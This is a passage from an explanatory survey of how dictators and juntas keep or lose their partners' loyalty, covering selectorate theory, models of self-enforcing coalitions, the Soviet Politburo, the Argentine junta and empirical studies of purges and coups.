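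The models also include little about the partners' beliefs. A shared cause should make betrayal less tempting, because a general who loses to a fellow believer still sees that cause advance. According to Gugliotta, the Argentine commanders all thought they were on a crusade against Marxism, but they disagreed bitterly about what should come after it. Officers and civilians in the government circulated at least 11 plans for the country's future in little more than a year. General Carlos Suárez Mason, who had been close to Videla and Viola since the military academy, turned against them partly because he thought the regime was too valuable to end with a quick return to democracy.

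Friendship had mixed effects too. In 1978, Viola fought hard to keep his friend Videla in office for three more years. But he had earlier cast doubt on a plan to keep Videla there until the end of 1982, because it would have blocked his own path to the presidency.

Partners who have committed crimes together have another reason to avoid a fight, since they may all be punished if the regime falls. In the game of the two generals, this raises *c*, the cost of a fight. With *p* = 0.7, doubling *c* from 20 to 40 raises the tolerable suspicion from zero to 50%. The Argentine commanders had a great deal to fear. Nearly 9,000 disappearances under their rule have been documented. All nine members of the first three juntas later stood trial, and five were convicted in December 1985, according to EBSCO's account of the trial. Yet the commanders told a military tribunal that they had never discussed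 the repression in depth at their weekly meetings, and the three services had no system for sharing intelligence about it. Shared guilt can restrain partners only if they expect to answer for it, and these men seem to have worried mainly about each other while in power.

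## Selectorate theory and the loyalty of small coalitions

Partners may also stay loyal out of self-interest, because they could lose their places if someone else took over. This risk is central to selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in several articles and a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*.

The *selectorate* is everyone from whom a leader could draw the supporters he needs, and S is its size. The *winning coalition* is the supporters who keep him in power, and W is the number he needs. S was tiny when Richard I of England died in 1199, because only 197 barons and the pope had a say in choosing his successor. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) contrasts this with the Soviet Union, where almost any citizen had some small chance of rising to political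 prominence. S was also large in Saddam Hussein's Iraq, where every adult had a vote, but in the paper's view Saddam needed only the Republican Guard and his own clan.

A leader can reward supporters with public goods, such as national defence and the rule of law, which benefit everyone, or with private ones, such as monopolies and bribes, which he can give to supporters alone. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) imagine a leader with $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If he needs ten supporters, he can give each of them $100, and they prefer the cash. If he needs 100, the cash comes to only $10 each, and they prefer the public good. Members of small coalitions therefore receive mostly private rewards, and have a lot to lose if they are left out of the next coalition.

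Proponents of selectorate theory illustrate the difference with Leopold II, who ruled both Belgium and the Congo. In Belgium, where he depended on an elected government, he backed public works and laws to protect women and children. In the Congo, which he owned personally and held with a small armed force, his agents used slave labour to collect ivory and rubber, and as many as ten million people may have died. Belgium and the Congo differed in far more than the size of the winning coalition, so the comparison is only suggestive.

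Suppose a rival tries to win over one of the leader's supporters. The rival can promise to spend the whole budget on the people who help him into office, and in the first year he may do so. After that he will want a coalition of the people he likes and trusts most, and the supporter can't know whether he will be included. If the rival needs W people and can pick them from a pool of S, the supporter's chance of a lasting place is W/S. With ten places and 10,000 candidates, that is one in a thousand.

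The current leader can offer supporters more security than a challenger can because he has already chosen the people he likes best, and in the model he has no reason to drop them. This is more optimistic than Svolik's assumption that nobody can rely on a ruler's promises to his allies. In practice, a supporter whom the leader could easily replace has good reason to be loyal but is also easy to purge.

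### The price of loyalty

A simplified version of the model can be used to calculate how much this fear is worth to a leader. It leaves out public goods and personal preferences, treats every dollar as equally valuable, and assumes that losing any one supporter topples the leader. Let *R* be the yearly budget, and *d* the weight a supporter gives to next year's money compared with this year's. With *d* = 0.9, he values $100 next year as much as $90 now.

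A loyal supporter who receives *v* every year has an income worth *v*/(1 − *d*) to him today. If he defects, he gets an equal share of the whole budget, R/W, in the first year. After that he has a W/S chance of receiving *v* every year from the new leader, which is worth (W/S) × *dv*/(1 − *d*). The leader has to make loyalty at least as attractive as defection. Setting the two equal and solving for *v* gives the least he can pay each supporter:

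*v* = (1 − *d*)(R/W) / (1 − *d*W/S).

The leader pays this to W people and keeps the rest. The table shows his share of the budget when he needs ten supporters.

| Size of selectorate (S) | Defector's chance of a lasting place (W/S) | Leader keeps if *d* = 0.9 | Leader keeps if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 82% | 33% |
| 12 | 83% | 60% | 14% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

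When the selectorate (S) has only 10 members, any new leader would need the same ten people, so a defector risks nothing and the leader has to match the rival's full offer. With two spare candidates, the leader can keep 60% of the budget, and with ten he can keep 82%. Adding thousands more makes little further difference.

The number of supporters cancels out of this version, so only the ratio W/S matters. A ruler who needs three officials and could choose them from 3,000 people can buy their loyalty cheaply. Three conspirators who control the army, the police and the treasury, and whom nobody could replace, are in the same position as the ten people in the bottom row. A small W is therefore not enough to make supporters loyal. They are loyal when the leader could replace them, whether with other people or with an AI system able to do their jobs, and the group is fragile when every member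 is indispensable.

A leader who has to hand over the whole budget also has no reserve for a crisis. If a foreign backer gave his rival a little extra money, he couldn't match the rival's new offer, while a leader with 10,000 potential supporters could easily match it from the money he keeps. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that such reserves help autocrats survive bad years.

In this model, supporters' patience mainly helps the leader, even though people who care about the future are often better at keeping bargains with each other. A patient supporter worries more about losing years of income, so he accepts less now. With 10,000 candidates, raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the leader's wage bill from half the budget to a tenth.

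The bottom rows of the table depend heavily on the assumption that one defection is enough. In the full model, a rival must also assemble W supporters. If W is more than about half of S, the leader can survive by keeping enough people loyal to deny the rival that number. With W = 10 and S = 12, three loyal people are enough, since they leave the rival with only nine. Under those rules, with private rewards alone and *d* = 0.9, the leader would keep about 96% of the budget instead of 60%.

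The leader's security therefore depends largely on what an indispensable person can do. If each of ten people can bring down the government by walking out, as a general might if his troops guard the capital, the leader is at the mercy of all of them. But if they can remove him only by agreeing on a successor, the need for near-unanimity protects him. A need for unanimity also produced the Argentine junta's deadlock in 1978.

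A leader might escape the fragile case by paying for more supporters than he needs. Any one of them could then do less damage by defecting, because a rival would have to bribe several at once. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conjecture that leaders would do this if a rival could topple them without first building a full coalition.

A new leader can't yet offer supporters the security that would let him pay them less for their loyalty. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) point out in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* that a leader who has just taken power is likely to reshuffle his coalition, so the people who helped him may lose their places whether they stay or defect. In the extreme case, their chance of a lasting place is W/S either way, and he has to spend everything to keep them, even with 10,000 replacements available. This is another reason a ruler's early years are so dangerous.

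The model leaves out supporters who want the top job themselves. Its challenger is a separate player, and members of the selectorate only choose between him and the leader. The model also gives every supporter equal weight, although in real coalitions some are much stronger than others. It therefore fits the relationship between a ruler and his lieutenants better than the rivalry between co-rulers such as Videla and Massera.

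### Juntas, monarchies and rigged elections

A few people run both juntas and one-party dictatorships, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues distinguish them by the size of the selectorate. Juntas and monarchies have a small winning coalition (W) and a small selectorate (S), because only senior officers or members of a few families can hope for a place. Autocracies that hold rigged elections have a small W and a very large S. Their leaders can replace a disloyal official with almost anyone, so officials have more reason to be loyal.

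In selectorate theory, a rigged election is useful to a leader even when everyone knows who will win. It gives almost everyone a tiny chance of joining the coalition, which reminds current members how many people could replace them. Leaders would choose to have a small coalition and a large pool of possible replacements if they could.

Their supporters in a small coalition would instead prefer to keep S small too, as in a junta or monarchy, so that any new leader would probably need them. In selectorate theory, a king and his court can agree on keeping the court small, because every new courtier dilutes the rewards. But if the court grows beyond a certain point, its members start to gain from further growth, since the king has to spend more to keep them loyal, while the king still wants it small.

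This gives partners in a junta something to fight about even if they agree on policy. A partner who becomes leader has an interest in bringing in outsiders who could replace the others. That interest also suggests another reading of the finding that military leaders who create a party tend to lead longer-lived regimes. Besides adding support, the party may supply replacements for the officers who carried out the coup.

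Leaders may also try to reduce the number of people they need. Smith (2023) describes a later version of the theory in which leaders who mainly fear a coup shrink the winning coalition, while those who mainly fear a popular revolt expand it and move towards democracy.

### Tests on leader survival

To test these ideas, researchers need numbers for W and S, but nobody has a list of the people each leader depends on. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built rough scores from Polity, a data set that rates countries' political institutions. For W, a country gets one point if its regime isn't military, another if there is some competition for the top office, a third if that office is open to people outside a hereditary line, and a fourth if stable political groups compete nationally. They then divide the total by four. S is 0 if the country has no legislature, 0.5 if the ruler or heredity determines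 who sits in it, and 1 if its members are popularly elected.

The 2018 study by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith applied these scores to political leaders around the world. Leaders with the smallest coalitions served longer on average, but they were far more likely to lose office irregularly, usually through a coup or an uprising.

| Coalition score (W) | Median years in office | Mean years in office | Share of exits that were irregular |
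|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 46% |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 21% |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1% |

The medians don't follow a neat pattern, and leaders with a score of 0.25 have the lowest. Leaders with the smallest coalitions have a high risk of losing power in their first year, but those who survive it are more likely than democratic leaders to still be in office after ten years.

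The main statistical analysis covers 1,473 leaders and adjusts for national income, economic growth, population, and the leader's age and health. Compared with the lowest score for S, the highest is associated with roughly half the risk of losing office through domestic politics and about one-fifth the risk of irregular removal. At face value, this strongly supports the idea that leaders are safer when they have a large pool of possible supporters.

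But the score for S records whether a country has an elected legislature, and many other theories link legislatures to rulers' survival. Legislatures might help partners monitor each other, as some accounts of power sharing suggest, or show would-be plotters that the ruler has support, as Timoneda argues. A ruler who already feels secure may also be more willing to hold elections. None of these explanations requires supporters to fear that the leader will replace them.

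The results for W partly support the theory. The overall risk of removal falls by about half between the first and fourth years for leaders with a coalition score of 0, but hardly changes for leaders with a score of 1. However, when Bueno de Mesquita and Smith analyse coups and uprisings separately, the risk for small-coalition leaders stays almost constant over time. The decline comes from regular exits, such as retirements and replacements under the existing rules.

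That seems to count against the view that a ruler who survives the early years has solved the problem of betrayal. It also seems to conflict with Svolik's figures on long-serving dictators, though coups' share of exits can shrink simply because more rulers die of old age. The 2018 category also includes popular uprisings and rebel victories, so it doesn't isolate betrayal by insiders.

Illness is a better test of the loyalty mechanism. A dying leader can't promise rewards for years to come, and his successor will probably reshuffle the coalition. In the simplified model with 10,000 candidates, *d* = 0.9 and a budget of 100, a healthy leader pays his supporters about 10. If they think he has an even chance of living to the next year, he has to pay them about 55.

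Leaders don't choose when they fall ill, so illness is closer to a natural experiment than coalition size is. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used obituaries to classify how former leaders died. They find that a leader in the last year of a chronic illness faces nearly four times a healthy leader's risk of removal. For other natural causes of death, which supporters were less likely to expect, the risk is about two and a half times a healthy leader's.

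A sick leader might also fall because illness makes him govern badly. The paper tests this by looking at economic growth, which should suffer if sick leaders are less competent. But growth was higher as chronically ill leaders approached death, which fits the prediction that they spend more to keep support. Still, their partners might abandon them for reasons outside the model, such as wanting to get ahead of a succession fight. Also, when coups and uprisings are counted alone, the estimated increase narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

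### Criticism and a newer measure

The strongest statistical criticism concerns the book's claims about policy. Democracies tend to have large coalitions, so it is hard to tell whether W has an effect separate from that of democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the book's attempt to separate the two effects mixed them together instead.

An ordinary regression doesn't use the overlap between W and democracy to estimate the effect of either one. The book removes from the democracy score everything W and S can predict, and uses what is left as its control, which attributes the whole overlap to W. Clarke and Stone show mathematically that this method biases the estimate for W exactly as much as leaving democracy out of the regression.

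Clarke and Stone reran 70 of the book's estimates with the actual democracy score. In 28 cases the result was no longer statistically significant, and in five it was significant in the opposite direction. For example, the book had concluded that governments with large coalitions spend more, but the corrected estimate suggests that they spend less. The book had also credited the largest coalitions with nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone consider more than four times too high.

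These corrections don't overturn the results on leader survival, which Clarke and Stone didn't re-examine. But Clarke and Stone report that the book's measures of W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99, so the two are almost impossible to distinguish in the data. The lesson about indispensable partners depends on that distinction, because it implies that two groups of ten can behave very differently if one has 10,000 possible replacements and the other has none.

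Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, object to applying the theory to autocracies at all. They doubt that anyone can usefully define a selectorate where formal rules for changing leaders are missing or don't matter. They also think the flawed measures of W and S cast doubt on the book's central claims about how long rulers survive. The coding of juntas supports their concern, because a military regime automatically loses a point on the W scale. That juntas have smaller coalitions is therefore an assumption built into the measure rather than a finding.

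The theory's creators have long admitted that their measures were crude. In a 2008 reply to Clarke and Stone, Morrow and his colleagues used a narrower control, Polity's rating of the constraints on the executive, the part of the democracy score that W doesn't contain. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also ran this version in 2018. They kept the old scores for W and S, arguing that critics had offered no systematic improvement and that the scores had worked well in many earlier tests.

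Four years later, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) offered their own improved measure of W in *A new indicator of coalition size*. They built it from V-Dem, which collects detailed ratings of political institutions, and compared it with eight common measures of regime type on 30 indicators of what governments provide. The new measure generally did better, including among non-democracies. That answers some of the complaints about measuring W, but the comparison covered government policy and not the survival of leaders.

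## Which coalitions can hold together without enforceable promises

Selectorate theory starts with a leader already in place. Gordon Tullock studied an earlier stage, when several people share power and any of them might try to take it all. In his 1987 book *Autocracy* he wrote that "the Junta characteristically shrinks to one man". He reasoned that sooner or later one member tries to build up more power than the rest. If he succeeds, he becomes the sole ruler. If he fails, the others get rid of him, and the smaller junta repeats the struggle until only one man is left.

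*Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) also assumes that promises can't be enforced, but reaches the opposite conclusion. A member who helps expel one partner may be the next to go, because nobody can be held to a promise that the expulsions will stop. If he sees this in time, he refuses to help, and the group survives.

### How partners hold each other back

In the model, each member has a fixed amount of *power*, such as the number of soldiers who obey him. A subgroup is *winning* if it has more than half of the whole group's power. A winning subgroup can always expel everyone else, and those expelled have no say in what happens next. Those who stay divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each wants the others who stay to have as little total power as possible.

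A group is *self-enforcing* if no subgroup is both able and willing to throw out the rest. Whether a subgroup is able to do this is simple arithmetic. To find out whether it is willing, its members have to work out what would happen to them afterwards, which they can do by starting with the smallest groups:

1. One person alone is self-enforcing, because nobody is left to expel him.
2. For any larger group, check every winning subgroup. If at least one of them would be self-enforcing on its own, its members can safely expel the rest, and the larger group breaks up.
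3. If every winning subgroup would itself break up, the larger group holds.

When several subgroups could safely take over, the one with the least total power does so, since its members get the biggest shares.

A coalition of two unequal partners always fails. If one has a power of 3 and the other 4, the stronger has more than half of the total and takes everything.

Three partners with powers of 3, 4 and 5 hold together. None of them has more than half of the total power, so nobody can act alone. Any two could expel the third and divide his share, and all three partners would rather belong to such a pair if it lasted. But the stronger member of any pair would then expel the weaker, so the weaker won't join the plot.

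In a parliament, 3 and 4 could safely form a government without 5, because 5 would keep his vote and could join 3 to block 4 from later governing alone. In a junta, 5 could be shot, and then he couldn't help 3. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore find that a ruling coalition can include more people when no rules protect the losers. They advise caution about this result, since many dictatorships have fewer potential rulers to begin with.

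If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins the group of 3, 4 and 5, the other three will expel him. Together they have 12 of the 22 units of power, and they know they will be safe with each other afterwards. He can't save himself by offering two of them a better deal, because he would be more powerful than any two of them combined and they would expect him to turn on them.

But a group may expel its weakest member rather than its strongest. If the members have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three weaker ones could expel the strongest, with 13 units against 10. They don't, because the member with 7 would then outweigh the other two, who have 6 together. Instead, the three strongest expel the member with 2. None of them can then outweigh the other two, since even 10 is less than 4 plus 7.

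The model predicts a single round of expulsions. Once a self-enforcing group is in charge, its members don't expel each other unless their strengths change or someone joins or leaves.

### Why three can hold and four cannot

When members are almost equally strong, whether a group holds together depends only on its size. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of later work, gives the group sizes that hold together when powers differ very slightly and when they are exactly equal. Applying the rule to groups of up to eight members gives these results.

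| Members at the start | If powers differ very slightly | If powers are exactly equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds | Holds |
| 2 | Shrinks to 1 | Holds |
| 3 | Holds | Shrinks to 2 |
| 4 | Shrinks to 3 | Holds |
| 5 | Shrinks to 3 | Shrinks to 4 |
| 6 | Shrinks to 3 | Shrinks to 4 |
| 7 | Holds | Shrinks to 4 |
| 8 | Shrinks to 7 | Holds |

When members differ only slightly in power, the stable group sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each being double the previous size plus one. A group of seven is stable because it takes at least four members to expel the rest, and a group of four, five or six would break up again. A group of eight to 14 can shrink safely to seven, so the next stable size is 15.

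Losing one member can therefore lead to the expulsion of several others. If one of seven nearly equal partners dies, six remain, and three of them can expel the other three. In a group of 15, seven others lose their places after one death. Adding a member can be dangerous too, because a group of seven that admits an eighth will expel somebody.

Coalitions of exactly equal members are stable at sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead, because half of the power is not enough to expel the other half. Neither of two equal partners can expel the other, so any two members of an equal trio can safely expel the third. Real partners are unlikely to be exactly equal, so the first set of sizes is more useful. Even so, it is not a reliable guide to choosing the size of a junta, because a tiny change in members' strength can determine whether a coalition is stable.

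The member with a power of 10 would have been better off with less. If he cut his power to 4.5, the members would have 3, 4, 4.5 and 5, and the three weakest, including him, would expel the one with 5. Raising his power to 11.5 wouldn't help, because the others would still have 12 between them, but at 12.5 he could expel them all. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a junta member may want to give up some of his guns, but they stress that this isn't a general rule, since extra power sometimes helps.

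Partners may also prefer a weak leader. Egorov and Sonin cite a model by Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin in which oligarchs want someone to contain their quarrels but often choose a weak dictator, because they fear a strong one would take their property.

### When Tullock is right

The trio survives only if its weakest member cares enough about the future. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when members care very little about it, every group ends in personal rule, as Tullock expected.

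The example of 3, 4 and 5 shows how strong the temptation is. While the trio lasts, the weakest member gets 3/12, or 25%, of the spoils every year. If he helps 4 to expel 5, the strongest member, he gets 3/7, or 43%, for one year and then nothing. Let *d* again be the weight he gives to next year's income compared with this year's. Staying loyal is worth 25/(1 − *d*) to him, which is less than 43 if *d* is below about 0.42. In that case he joins the plot, and a year later 4 expels him and rules alone.

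Few people are that impatient by nature, but danger can have the same effect. If the weakest member thinks there is a 60% chance that a revolt will overthrow the whole junta before next year, *d* can't be higher than 0.4, however patient he is. In this model, an outside threat can break up a ruling group if the members think they will probably lose anyway, although such threats are often supposed to unite the group.

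In selectorate theory, supporters' patience mainly helps the leader. Among partners of roughly equal strength, it protects them from each other.

More recent theory gives Tullock some support. In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) asks which voting rules would survive a vote, held under those same rules, on whether to replace them. The model assumes that each voter wants to be on the winning side of future decisions as often as possible. In one version, each voter is equally likely to support or oppose any future proposal, independently of the others, and voters who are indifferent between two rules may vote for either. Gafni proves that in this version only dictatorship, in which one person's vote decides everything, is sure to survive.

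A group of three partners who decide by majority shows how other rules can fail. Each partner gets his way 75% of the time, because he loses only when both of the others oppose him. Now suppose someone proposes a rule under which a motion passes only if partners A and B both support it. A and B would still get their way 75% of the time, while C would drop to 50%. A and B lose nothing by the change, so they might vote for it, and C can't stop them.

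They gain nothing by it either, so the result depends on what indifferent people do. If they vote to keep the existing rule, majority rule among three partners survives whatever the partners expect about future decisions. In a group of five, however, some expectations would lead the members to replace majority rule. The voters in these versions don't look ahead. Gafni separately considers voters who do, and finds that a rule may survive because people fear what would replace its replacement, which is much the same fear that keeps 3 from joining 4.

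### The Politburo

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's main historical example is the Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making committee. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), they count 40 members appointed between 1919 and 1952. Of these, 28 died during the period, including 17 whom the Politburo itself decided to execute, many of them during Stalin's Great Terror.

These numbers fit the model's assumptions well, since members could get rid of each other permanently and no rule or court stopped them. But they don't show that the Politburo ever became self-enforcing, and the killing lasted much longer than one round. The model can explain later rounds if deaths, appointments or promotions kept changing the balance of power. Without separate evidence of each member's strength, though, it could explain almost any sequence of purges after the fact.

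Egorov and Sonin also apply the model to the end of Stalin's rule. They give Stalin a power of 20 and Lavrenty Beria, the security chief, 10. Nikita Khrushchev, Georgy Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin have 3, 4 and 5. The total is 42, so Stalin has slightly less than half. The other four have 22 and could remove him together, but Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin, with a combined 12, would then expel Beria. Beria can foresee this, so he has no reason to help.

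Stalin can't expel anyone without an ally, and nobody should want to help him, because expelling even the weakest member would leave Stalin with 20 of the remaining 39 units of power, enough to throw out everyone else. So all five stay until Stalin dies, and then the three weakest turn on Beria, as they did in 1953.

This neatly explains why Beria might have been safer with Stalin alive, but nobody measured these powers. The economists chose numbers that give the right result, and Stalin's number matters most. If he had 23 instead of 20, he would outweigh the other four combined and, in the model, would have no reason to keep them.

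Historians' accounts don't settle whether Stalin had that much power. Egorov and Sonin cite work by Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk for the view that even Stalin needed temporary coalitions in his last decade. Yet Khlevniuk, in the passage that Svolik quotes, describes Stalin's rule as the one period of dictatorship in Soviet history.

In theory, Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin should have been a stable trio, but by 1958 Khrushchev had pushed the other two aside. Their strengths may have changed after 1953, or people outside the trio may have mattered too. Either way, the three numbers representing their strengths were a poor guide to how long the trio would last.

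Evidence from other countries is broader but less direct. Egorov and Sonin cite research by Patrick Francois, Ilia Rainer and Francesco Trebbi, who found that African ruling coalitions are relatively large and represent ethnic groups roughly in proportion to the groups' size. A later study of elites in sub-Saharan Africa and China rejected the idea that the winner of a power struggle takes everything. Both findings count against Tullock's claim that ruling groups naturally shrink to one man. They don't show that fear of the next expulsion holds these coalitions together, since a ruler might share offices widely to prevent rebellions.

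### Hidden strength, luck and outsiders

The members of a self-enforcing group have to know how strong everyone is. In the trio with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the strongest becomes a dictator if he raises his power above 7, the combined power of the other two, so they have to notice that he is gaining power before he passes that total.

Egorov and Sonin build this into a model of a ruling party with three factions, in which the leader's faction gains one unit of power each period. It starts with 5 and would reach 8 after three periods. The other two factions replace the leader when his faction reaches 7. They don't act sooner because each change of leader does them a little harm. They give the job to the weakest faction, which will take longest to become dangerous. Egorov and Sonin offer this as a simple explanation of how a party can replace its leaders regularly.

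The other members have to act at exactly the right time. If the leader hides one unit of power, they think he has 6 when he has 7, and by the time they act he has 8. This is the danger in Svolik's account of how power-sharing breaks down.

The model also leaves out luck, which can make partnerships safer. Suppose that each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the power. A partner with 4 who attacks a partner with 3 then has a 57% chance of getting everything. On average that is worth no more than the 57% he already has, so even small losses from fighting make peace the better choice. This pair can therefore last, which it never could under the original rules. Similarly, 3 and 4 would gain nothing on average by attacking 5 together. Surprise can make an attack worthwhile, as it does in the game of the two generals, by giving the attacker better odds than his share of the power.

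When luck decides fights, the rivals' history can matter as well as their strength. In another model in Egorov and Sonin's survey, a ruler and a challenger fight, and the winner decides whether to kill the loser or spare him and risk another challenge. A ruler who killed his predecessor is more likely to be killed if he loses, because the winner has more reason to fear him. Depending on what earlier rulers did, the same two rivals might therefore take turns in office for the rest of their lives or fight until one kills the other.

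Outsiders can also change the result. Egorov and Sonin describe an elite whose members normally choose a leader among themselves by an equal lottery, though any member can force an open election instead. Candidates in an open election promise all the spoils to voters, so the winner keeps only the satisfaction of holding office. Suppose the spoils are worth 100 and the satisfaction 20. With five members, the lottery is worth 120/5, or 24, to each of them, which is more than the 20 an election winner keeps, so nobody calls an election. With seven, the lottery is worth only about 17 to each, and someone does. Egorov and Sonin suggest that this helps explain Mexico's move to competitive elections in the 1990s, when falling oil prices reduced the spoils.

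A foreign army or a force of AI systems that obeyed one member could also shift the balance of power, even if the partners' own strengths stayed the same.

The Argentine junta is a hard case for the model. On a simple count of soldiers, the army should have expelled the navy and air force at once, but it went on sharing power with them for years. A war between the services would have hurt even the winner, and Videla couldn't be sure that his corps commanders would fight one. The model treats a general's troops as part of his own strength, but he has that strength only as long as they obey him.

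## Purges and what they cost the rulers who order them

A ruler can sometimes remove a dangerous general without a fight by giving his command to someone else. Such a purge can make the ruler safer even while it ruins his army, and he may accept the damage for that reason. Every purge leaves the ruling group smaller, but this doesn't by itself prove, as sceptics can argue, that ruling groups destroy themselves.

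### When rulers purge

Sudduth tested whether rulers purge when a coup is unlikely, rather than when they fear one most, by searching news reports on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. A purge meant dismissing, demoting or replacing someone who controlled armed force, such as an officer or defence minister. The victim also had to be popular enough to be a threat, have criticised the leader's policies or be suspected of plotting. Sudduth excluded victims who had openly resisted the leader's own coup. Leaders purged in 320 of 3,200 leader-years (one leader in one year), or one in ten.

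In his first year, a leader who took power in a coup has about three times other leaders' odds of ordering a purge. That would raise a 5% chance of a purge that year to about 14%. By the fifth year the ratio is down to about 1.5, and after the sixth the difference is no longer statistically significant.

Few of the victims were purged for ties to the previous leader. When Sudduth excludes those who were, only 17 of the 320 cases drop out, and the first-year odds are still about 2.4 times as high. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in 1969 and within months dismissed three of the officers who had put him there. One of them, Major el Atta, organised a coup, but too few officers joined him, and Nimeiry's side executed him.

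Leaders who take power in a coup also start out safer. In the first year, their odds of losing office to another coup are about a third of other leaders', though this advantage fades within about three years. Sudduth argues that a successful coup shows everyone how many armed men support the new ruler, so potential challengers expect to be alone, but this information soon goes out of date. If this is right, rulers who arrive by coup have a short, safer period in which to purge their allies, while the early years are especially dangerous for rulers who arrive by other means.

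Greater ruthlessness doesn't seem to explain why men who lead coups purge more, because ruthlessness should last and the extra purging is temporary. They also don't seem to stop because they have run out of rivals, since leaders who had already carried out more purges were, if anything, more likely to purge again.

Sudduth also estimates each leader's yearly risk of a coup and compares it with the usual risk in that country. When the risk is two percentage points below the usual level, the odds of a purge are between 16% and 23% higher. This test is not fully independent of the first, because the risk estimate depends partly on how the leader took power and how long ago, which the first test had already linked to purges.

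### After a failed coup

A ruler who survives a coup attempt gets a similar opportunity. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, covers dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, including 139 failed coups. It measures personal rule on a scale from 0 to 1, using eight signs of control over the security forces and the ruling party, such as whether the dictator has his own paramilitary force. The score rises by an average of 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and 0.06 in a year with a failed one. In their model, a typical dictator's score rises from 0.37 to 0.50 within two years of a failed coup.

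A failed coup forces people to take sides, so the ruler learns who his enemies are. Insiders who didn't join the coup see that a rival faction nearly replaced them, and they may accept a stronger ruler as protection.

In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi at first shared power with a council of 12 officers. He gave up the premiership in 1972 and his remaining administrative duties in 1974, and his influence seemed to be shrinking. In 1975 some of the council's members and other officers attempted a coup. Gaddafi cut the council to five members and abolished it two years later. He also began to fill sensitive army posts with men from his own tribe, and he ruled until 2011.

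Timoneda and colleagues estimated the effect of failed coups by comparing 23 periods of rule that included one to a weighted average of similar periods that did not. Scores in the two groups had followed much the same path before the coup attempts, but a year afterward they were 0.06 higher in the group with failed coups. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars had no comparable effect, which suggests that danger alone doesn't give a ruler this opportunity. Purges are one of the eight signs in the score, so part of the rise is true by definition, but dictators' control over the security forces still rises when the researchers leave purges out. The long-run effect is weaker, and it isn't statistically significant by the normal standard once the usual controls are included.

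Sometimes a purge provokes a coup attempt. On December 10, 1967, Algeria's leader, Houari Boumédiène, dismissed or reassigned five members of the ruling council, most of them allies of the army commander, Tahar Zbiri. Within days Zbiri sent tanks towards Algiers, but he had overestimated his support, and units loyal to Boumédiène stopped them. Boumédiène took personal command of the armed forces, and by 1970 the council had shrunk from 26 members to 14. He stayed in power until he fell fatally ill in 1978.

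A study of failed coups includes only rulers who survived them. Obote in Uganda and Sharif in Pakistan also moved against their army commanders, and both lost power. A purge may greatly strengthen a ruler who survives it, but he can't be sure in advance that he will.

### Able subordinates are also able traitors

The ruler then has to fill the empty posts. A capable replacement would do the job better, but Egorov and Sonin argue that he would also be easier to persuade to betray the ruler. In their model, a ruler relies on a lieutenant to tell him which plots are serious, and a serious plot succeeds only if the lieutenant joins it. The lieutenant always recognises a serious plot, but he sometimes mistakes a harmless one for a serious one, and a less able lieutenant makes this mistake more often.

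Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 plots are harmless. If the lieutenant stays loyal, he just gets his normal pay. If he joins a plot that fails, the ruler punishes him and he loses 100. If he joins one that succeeds, he keeps the plotters' bribe, and the ruler is no longer there to punish him.

| | Able lieutenant | Poor lieutenant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless plots he recognises | 90% | 50% |
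| False alarms per 100 plots | 8 | 40 |
| Chance that a plot he thinks serious really is | 71% | 33% |
| Bribe needed to turn him | More than 40 | More than 200 |

The able lieutenant saves the ruler 32 false alarms, but plotters can win him over with a fifth of the bribe a less able one would need, because he has better reason to believe they will succeed. In general, if θ is the share of plots that are harmless, λ the share of harmless plots that he recognises as harmless, and *c* the punishment, he betrays the ruler for any bribe above *c*θ(1 − λ)/(1 − θ).

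The trade-off gets worse when serious plots are common, because a ruler with many real enemies most needs a lieutenant with good judgement but also has the most reason to fear one. If half of all plots are serious, the less able lieutenant's price falls from 200 to 50 and the abler one's from 40 to 10.

The political scientist Alexei Zakharov reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In his model, an able official has less to lose if the ruler falls because he can expect the next one to want him too, while an official with no talent is loyal because nobody else would hire him. Supporters have the same fear in selectorate theory, but here how much a supporter has to fear depends on his own ability.

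Egorov and Sonin cite evidence from China that rulers do trade competence for loyalty. Bai and Zhou found that during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, the most competent members of the elite lost their posts to mediocre people. A study of 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army found that when leaders worried more about threats at home than abroad, they favoured loyal officers over those with combat experience. But according to another study, the Communist Party after Mao avoided this trade-off by rotating officials between jobs, so a well-organised party may be able to get both loyalty and competence.

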